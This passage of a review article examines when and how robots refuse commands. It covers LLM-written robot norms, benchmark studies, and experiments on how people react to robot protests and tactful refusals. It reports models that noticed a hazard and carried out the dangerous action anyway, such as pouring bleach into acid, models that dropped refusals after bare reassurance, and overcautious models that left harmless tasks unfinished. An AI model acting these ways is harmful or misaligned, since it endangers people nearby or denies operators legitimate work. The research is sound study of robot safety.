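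The knife rule is just as narrow, since scissors would need their own rule. Many norms also depend on facts that are easy to miss, and no specification can list every such case. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gives the example of pouring a clear liquid into a laboratory's waste beaker, which is routine unless the liquid is bleach and the beaker contains acid.

Language models can now do much of the work of writing norms for robots. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a model generate more than 13,000 rules from its stored knowledge of 824 works, mostly science fiction. While merging these into a list of 128, the model rejected 1,446 candidates that overlapped with others and 579 that it classed as ethically problematic. One raw rule, drawn from the 1920 play *R.U.R.*, allowed a robot to use violence in self-defence, and an automatic round of amendments removed this loophole.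 Sermanet and colleagues still want people to review any such list before a robot uses it.

### What learned models can do now

Scheutz and colleagues supported their 2022 case with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They cited tests by Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti in which its text was readable but lacked accuracy and coherence. That description was fair to GPT-3 but is a poor guide to models in 2026. The objection about competence has weakened much more than the objection that a stated reason may not be the real one.

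Models already judge a robot's behaviour fairly well. Sermanet and colleagues had three people rate possible answers to 51 dilemmas, some based on "Runaround" and *2001*. On the 189 answers where all three agreed, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model since superseded, matched them 79.4% of the time without written rules and 95.8% of the time with an amended version of Asimov's Three Laws in its instructions. The robots in the original stories matched human judgment 21.2% of the time.

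The gain from written rules is probably smaller than it looks, because the model also had an easier task when it was given rules. It had to determine whether an answer violated them, rather than whether the answer was desirable. Rules helped much more when the researchers told the model to swap good and bad. Its score then fell to 23.3% without rules, but was 92.3% with a list of 128 heavily amended rules. That list is about 309,000 characters, far too long for most people to check.

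*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scheutz's lab and the Army Research Laboratory, found that the models it tested had more trouble finding the relevant norm than applying one they were given. The researchers gave twelve models 9,000 short scenes, each with an ambiguous request. In one, Jordan is cooking and asks Taylor for "the mug" when one mug is clean and two are dirty. People cook with clean things, so Jordan presumably wants the clean one. If Jordan were washing up, the request would presumably be for a dirty one.

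Given only the description, the models picked the expected object less than half the time on average. The best, GPT-4.1, picked it 57% of the time. Adding a version of the scene in formal logic raised GPT-4.1's score only to 60%. When the researchers also listed the norms, its score rose to 99.6%, and the average for all twelve models rose to 71%.

This appears to be strong support for explicit norms, but the prompt listed the norms on which the scenes were built, which nearly gave away the answers. People also disagreed about the scenes. In the 51 human-tested scenes from which the researchers generated the rest, participants chose the expected object alone in only 31% to 65% of responses, depending on the norm, so some of the models' errors are readings that many people share. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better without the list.

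The more serious problem in 2026 is that a model can recognize a danger and go ahead anyway. Alt gave six recent models eleven tasks in which something in the scene made a harmless-sounding instruction dangerous. The models chose the hazardous action in 14% of episodes when they answered in chat and in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The three models with downloadable weights accounted for the increase. Across all settings, the models had flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of the unsafe episodes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked out that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, but it poured the bleach anyway, planning to mention the gas in its final report.

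Arnold and colleagues worried that robots would give false reasons for refusing. Here the reason is correct, but it has no effect on what the arm does. The Tufts software, by contrast, blocks an action because it has concluded that the action is unsafe.

Models that did refuse often complied after a bare reassurance. In one task, a model refuses to put a *Salmonella* culture in a fridge meant for reagents, and the operator replies that the fridge is fine until the morning. In the study, 74% of reversals followed this kind of reply, which adds no information about the hazard. The 2022 Tufts robot would at least check whether the speaker was trusted, though a laboratory supervisor probably would be. Alt suggests a better test, which is to require anyone who overrides a refusal to acknowledge the specific hazard.

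The two OpenAI models in the study, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, never gave in during 1,131 episodes with such pressure. But when they controlled the arm, they left 20% and 28% of the harmless control tasks unfinished. Closed models do not always do so well. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them, including these two. They refused 73% of dangerous requests in text but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot, and trials on a real robot gave similar results. In the 174 real trials where a model obeyed an order to put a can of compressed air on a burner, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models mention these hazards in text.

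### Joining rules to a learned robot

One possible remedy is to let a learned model move the robot and have separate software check each action. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing framework that supports such checks through "guards", which can change or reject any action before the robot carries it out. The paper's example guards keep the robot within its mechanical limits. A guard that enforced the rule about Ravenna's mug would also need to identify the object the robot was holding and its owner.

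In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to get facts about the robot's situation from the learned model that controls it. They connected DIARC to OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a plain-language command directly into robot movements. For each of the model's 33 internal layers, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect facts such as whether the gripper is holding a bowl or whether the bowl is on the plate. The system passes these facts to DIARC as symbols such as grasped(bowl_1), and DIARC can then detect contradictions, such as a bowl that is both on the plate and in a drawer.

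The probes were more than 90% accurate in most layers, but the test was easy. All ten simulated tasks involved moving a black bowl to a plate, and the researchers collected only successful runs. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the scenes varied too little. They removed facts that almost never changed but did not balance the rest, so a probe that always predicted "no" would have scored 95% on a fact that was true in 5% of frames.

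The combined system monitors the robot but has no norms and doesn't refuse commands. Lu and colleagues leave intervention by DIARC to future work. If DIARC did intervene, it could stop the arm on the grounds that the bowl belonged to Ravenna, and that justification would be accurate because DIARC's own reasoning would have caused the stop. DIARC still couldn't explain why OpenVLA had reached for the bowl, since a probe shows that a fact can be read from the network's activity but doesn't establish that the fact caused the movement.

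## How people respond when a robot refuses

A refusal achieves little if the person overrides the robot or gets the job done another way. Before they built a robot that could decide to refuse, the Tufts researchers tested whether a robot's objections could change people's minds. Briggs and Scheutz published the first results in 2012 in *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress*. They expected future robots to have an override and wanted something that would make an operator think before using it.

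### The red tower

*How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2014) describes all three experiments. Each participant, a Tufts student, waited alone with a Nao while the experimenter left to check a microphone. The Nao put the last can on a red tower of soda cans and raised its arms in triumph. It said that it had built the tower itself, that this had taken a long time, and that it was very proud. The experimenter returned, gave the participant a headset and moved the robot to the middle of the room. The robot then asked the participant to be careful around its tower.

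There were also a blue tower and a yellow one, and the participant's task was to order the robot to knock towers down. According to the written instructions, one tower was enough, but the robot would be tested better if more cans fell. The experimenter left again and operated the robot from outside. Experiments like this, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants may believe is autonomous, are called Wizard-of-Oz studies.

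In Experiment 1, the robot obeyed every order from half of the participants but protested when the other half chose the red tower. At the first order it said that it had just built the tower, and at the second that it had worked really hard on it. At the third it said "Please, no!", knelt, lowered its head into its hand and made sobbing noises. At the fourth it gave in and walked slowly to the tower with its head down, then sobbed again. If a participant switched to another tower and later came back to the red one, the robot refused at least once more.

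| Group | Participants | Left the red tower standing |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no protest | 10 | 0 |
| Experiment 1, protest | 10 | 4 |
| Experiment 2, protest | 13 | 8 |
| Experiment 3, protest on another robot's behalf | 14 | 7 |

Only Experiment 1 had a comparison group. All 10 participants toppled the red tower when the robot didn't protest, and 6 of 10 did when it protested. Briggs and Scheutz call this difference significant, with p = .0433 on Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small samples. The calculation is short. Four of the 20 participants spared the tower. There are 4,845 ways to pick 4 people out of 20, and in 210 of them all four come from the protest group. If the protest had no effect, the chance of that result would be 210/4,845, or .0433. (The 2012 paper prints .4334, evidently with the decimal point in the wrong place.)

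That figure is one-sided: it counts only results in which the protest makes people more likely to spare the tower. A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, in which all four people who spared the tower come from the group that met no protest. This doubles the value to about .087, which is above the usual threshold of .05. Briggs and Scheutz justified the one-sided test by saying that a protest would, if anything, make people more hesitant. That is reasonable, but people can also respond to a sobbing robot by teasing it. One participant in the later experiments wrote that next time they would topple the red tower first and "see her mood while knocking down the others".

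The later experiments make chance a less likely explanation. Across all three experiments, 19 of the 37 people in the protest groups left the tower standing. Comparing them with the 10 people who faced no protest gives a two-sided p-value of about .003. But this is a looser comparison, because 27 of the 37 took part in separate experiments that had no comparison group.

Experiment 2 repeated the protest condition with 13 new participants, and 8 of them spared the tower. One of the 8 never ordered the robot to topple it, so the robot never protested. In the discussion section of the 2014 paper, Briggs and Scheutz write that 6 of the 13 knocked the tower down, which doesn't match the 5 implied by their results. The 2012 paper also reports that 8 spared it, so the 6 is probably a mistake.

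Experiment 3 tested whether people spared the tower for the sake of the robot that built it or to stop the distress in front of them. A second Nao watched the first one build the tower. The experimenter then removed the builder, and the second Nao took the orders and protested on the builder's behalf. Only the first motive should have led fewer people to spare the tower than in Experiment 2. Half of the 14 participants spared it, and Briggs and Scheutz took the lack of a significant difference from Experiment 2 as support for the second motive. But with only 27 people in the two groups, the experiments could easily have missed a real difference.

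### Why some people stopped and others didn't

Nearly everyone hesitated when the robot protested. In Experiment 1, 8 of the 10 people who met a protest sent the robot to another tower, at least for a while, and the other 2 had left the red tower for last. Some tried to bargain, although their instructions listed only four commands the robot would understand. One offered to help rebuild the tower. Another tried to trick the robot by rebuilding the fallen yellow tower in front of the red one, hoping it would walk through both.

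The protest also made people less comfortable. On a scale from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 9 (very comfortable), they rated giving the order at 5.0 on average, against 8.5 in the group without a protest. But discomfort doesn't explain who stopped, since people who went ahead and people who gave up did not differ significantly in their reported comfort.

A belief that the robot was acting on its own does not explain it either. In Experiment 2, participants who toppled the tower were more inclined to think that someone was controlling the robot remotely, which was true. Because they were asked about this at the end, they may have thought so all along and discounted the sobbing, or they may have decided it afterwards to excuse what they had done. Participants in Experiment 3 rated the robot as more autonomous than those in Experiment 2 did, but they did not spare the tower more often. The questionnaire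 also had many items, so a few significant differences could have arisen by chance.

Briggs and Scheutz predicted that a less humanlike robot would cause less hesitation, but the follow-up experiments did not support this. According to the summary by Briggs and colleagues, the protest dissuaded people whether or not the robot was humanoid, and whether it spoke its objections or displayed them as text. They report that roughly a third to a half of participants gave up before the robot ran out of refusals. The text result is useful for robot designers because it suggests that the effect doesn't depend on a plaintive voice.

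These results do not show that people will listen to a robot's moral objection. Whether to spare a tower of cans is not a moral dilemma, and the participants gave up nothing by sparing it, since they had to topple only one tower to complete the task. Briggs and Scheutz doubt that many people would have spared it if they could have earned a lot of money by toppling all three. The participants were also all students at one university, and each met the robot only once.

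The protest also mixed reasons with distress. The robot mentioned its hard work and then sobbed, so the results can't show which persuaded people. The robots in the 2015 videos give a reason without showing emotion, and the tower experiments provide little evidence of how well that works. Briggs and Scheutz proposed a better test, in which the second robot would object that destroying another agent's property is unethical. They also wanted to know how people would react to a plainly unjustified protest.

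### Tears as a tool

One participant in the first experiments reported being "marginally more susceptible to robotic emotional manipulation than I had expected." Briggs and Scheutz were concerned that a robot that acts distressed could upset people and encourage a one-sided attachment, in which someone gives time and care to a machine that feels nothing instead of to a person or animal. They were especially concerned about lonely people, who are more inclined to see human qualities in things and might withdraw further from others. They also warned that displays of distress could steer people towards harmful acts as easily as away from them.

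The two researchers advised weighing the harm a display of emotion might prevent against the distress and attachment it might cause. In principle, a designer could avoid the problem by having robots show only emotions they really have, but they thought this would not be feasible in the near term.

The sobbing Nao also fails the standard that Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz later set, that a stated reason must be the real one. The Nao had no pride or grief, and it refused because a hidden experimenter was following a script. That was acceptable in an experiment about people's reactions, but a working robot that used the same script to protect a patient or a bystander would be lying for a good cause, and people who found out might take its next warning less seriously.

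### How blunt should a refusal be?

A robot can state an honest reason gently or harshly. Linguists analyse the difference using "face", the public self-image that people try to protect. Positive face is the wish for others to approve of oneself and one's wants, and negative face is the wish to act freely, without imposition. Face threat is how much an utterance damages either. An order threatens the listener's negative face. A refusal on moral grounds threatens the positive face of the person who gave the order, because it expresses disapproval of what they wanted, and it may also get in the way of their plans.

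In *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), Jackson, Wen and Williams tested the idea that a refusal's face threat should be proportional to how wrong the request is. They work at the Colorado School of Mines, where Tom Williams, who took a doctorate at Tufts, directs a robotics lab. They recruited 60 people online and analysed answers from 58. Participants watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot made by SoftBank, teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student leaves to take a phone call, the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet.

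The robot refuses either with a mild question, such as whether the student is sure about the request, or with a rebuke: "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply, in varying order, and rated the robot after each.

Participants found the rebuke for the hint much too harsh. This was the clearest result, with a Bayes factor of about 89,000. A Bayes factor measures how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. This was also the only combination that clearly made people like the robot less than they had at the start, with a Bayes factor of 96. Participants tended to find the mild question about the wallet not harsh enough, though the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and they did not like the robot significantly less. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise designers who are unsure to choose the gentler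 wording.

The evidence strongly supports the half of the hypothesis that says not to scold people for small things, but only weakly supports the other half, that a serious wrong calls for a sharp reply. The robot's wording did not change how wrong participants thought the request was. The participants were bystanders watching a video, and someone whom a robot has just rebuked in person may react differently. The study also did not measure whether either reply would make the student drop the request.

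### Tact against transparency

In 2021, Briggs and colleagues drew on this experiment to argue more broadly that robots should be tactful. They say a robot should consider how serious the violation is, whether the speaker knew about it, and how sure the robot is of its own judgment. It should then estimate how much blame the speaker deserves and how much of that blame it can reasonably express. A public rebuke may do more to uphold a norm than a private one, but it embarrasses the speaker more and can lower the robot's standing in the group. They expect brief, direct wording to work best when time is short or someone could get hurt.

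They also describe software that chooses the words. It generates several candidate sentences, ranks them separately by criteria such as politeness, and then merges the rankings, weighting each criterion according to the situation. How to set those weights is an open question, and people's preferences are not always a good guide. In a second video experiment, with 118 participants, men liked a male-presenting robot more after it refused strongly but liked a female-presenting robot less after the same refusal. A designer who tuned refusals only for likeability would make female-presenting robots more deferential.

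In their 2022 paper, Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams argued instead that transparency should outweigh saving face, even when the robot has to say "I do not trust you". Scheutz co-wrote both papers, and the two positions are compatible as long as tact changes only the tone. For example, the robot could say that it doesn't know the speaker well enough to rely on their word, which is kinder and gives the same reason.

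Tact conflicts with the 2022 standard when it changes what the person learns. Briggs and colleagues suggest that a robot's social standing may not allow it to refuse as strongly as the speaker deserves. A robot that followed this advice might tell a junior technician plainly what was wrong with an order but give the director only a vague explanation, even though the director can do more damage. Under the 2022 standard, both should hear the reason.

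Jackson and colleagues suggest that a robot should sometimes cite morality alongside its inability to do something, or even instead of it, so that it doesn't seem to condone the request. The 2015 robot, which checks first whether it knows how to do a task, would probably answer an order to search a wallet by saying that it didn't know how, as if it would otherwise be willing. But if inability stopped the robot, citing only morality would misreport the cause. Giving both reasons would be honest if the software had checked both.

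No experiment in these papers compares a tactful but vague refusal with a blunt but informative one. Until one does, it is safer for a robot to phrase its refusal tactfully and still give the full reason, especially when the listener needs the reason to avoid harm.

### Offering an alternative

A robot can also soften a refusal by offering to help in another way. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), two researchers in Kyiv, collected ratings of such replies for the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, a simulated environment for training and testing software that decides when to refuse. They gave 54 people ten short written scenarios in which someone asks a robot to do something clearly risky. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate heavier than its rated limit. The robot either lifts it, refuses and expresses concern about harm, or refuses and offers to fetch a dolly.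 For each scenario, each participant saw one of the three replies, chosen at random.

Participants rated their trust in the obedient robot at an average of 2.84 on a scale from 1 to 7. A refusal that expressed concern averaged 6.11, and one that offered an alternative averaged 6.20. Participants judged offering an alternative the safest response and expressing concern the most empathetic. People evidently don't lose trust in a robot merely because it refuses an order, at least when they can see that the order was dangerous.

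None of the replies was a bare "no", so the ratings do not show that kindness or an alternative improves on one. No scenario included a harmless order, so nobody rated a robot that refused without good cause. The participants were 22 years old on average, and most lived in Ukraine. Kuzmenko and Shvai acknowledge that the sample is small and may not represent other cultures.

These gaps carry over into the simulation, which uses formulas in place of a person's reactions. Kuzmenko and Shvai say they fitted the effects of each kind of refusal to the ratings. Those effects include a penalty for refusing without explanation, though no participant had rated such a refusal. Their trust formula also adds the same amount for an explained refusal whether or not the order was dangerous. One trained program averaged 19 refusals per episode and still had a trust score of 0.98 out of 1. A real person might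 be less patient with a robot that refused that often.
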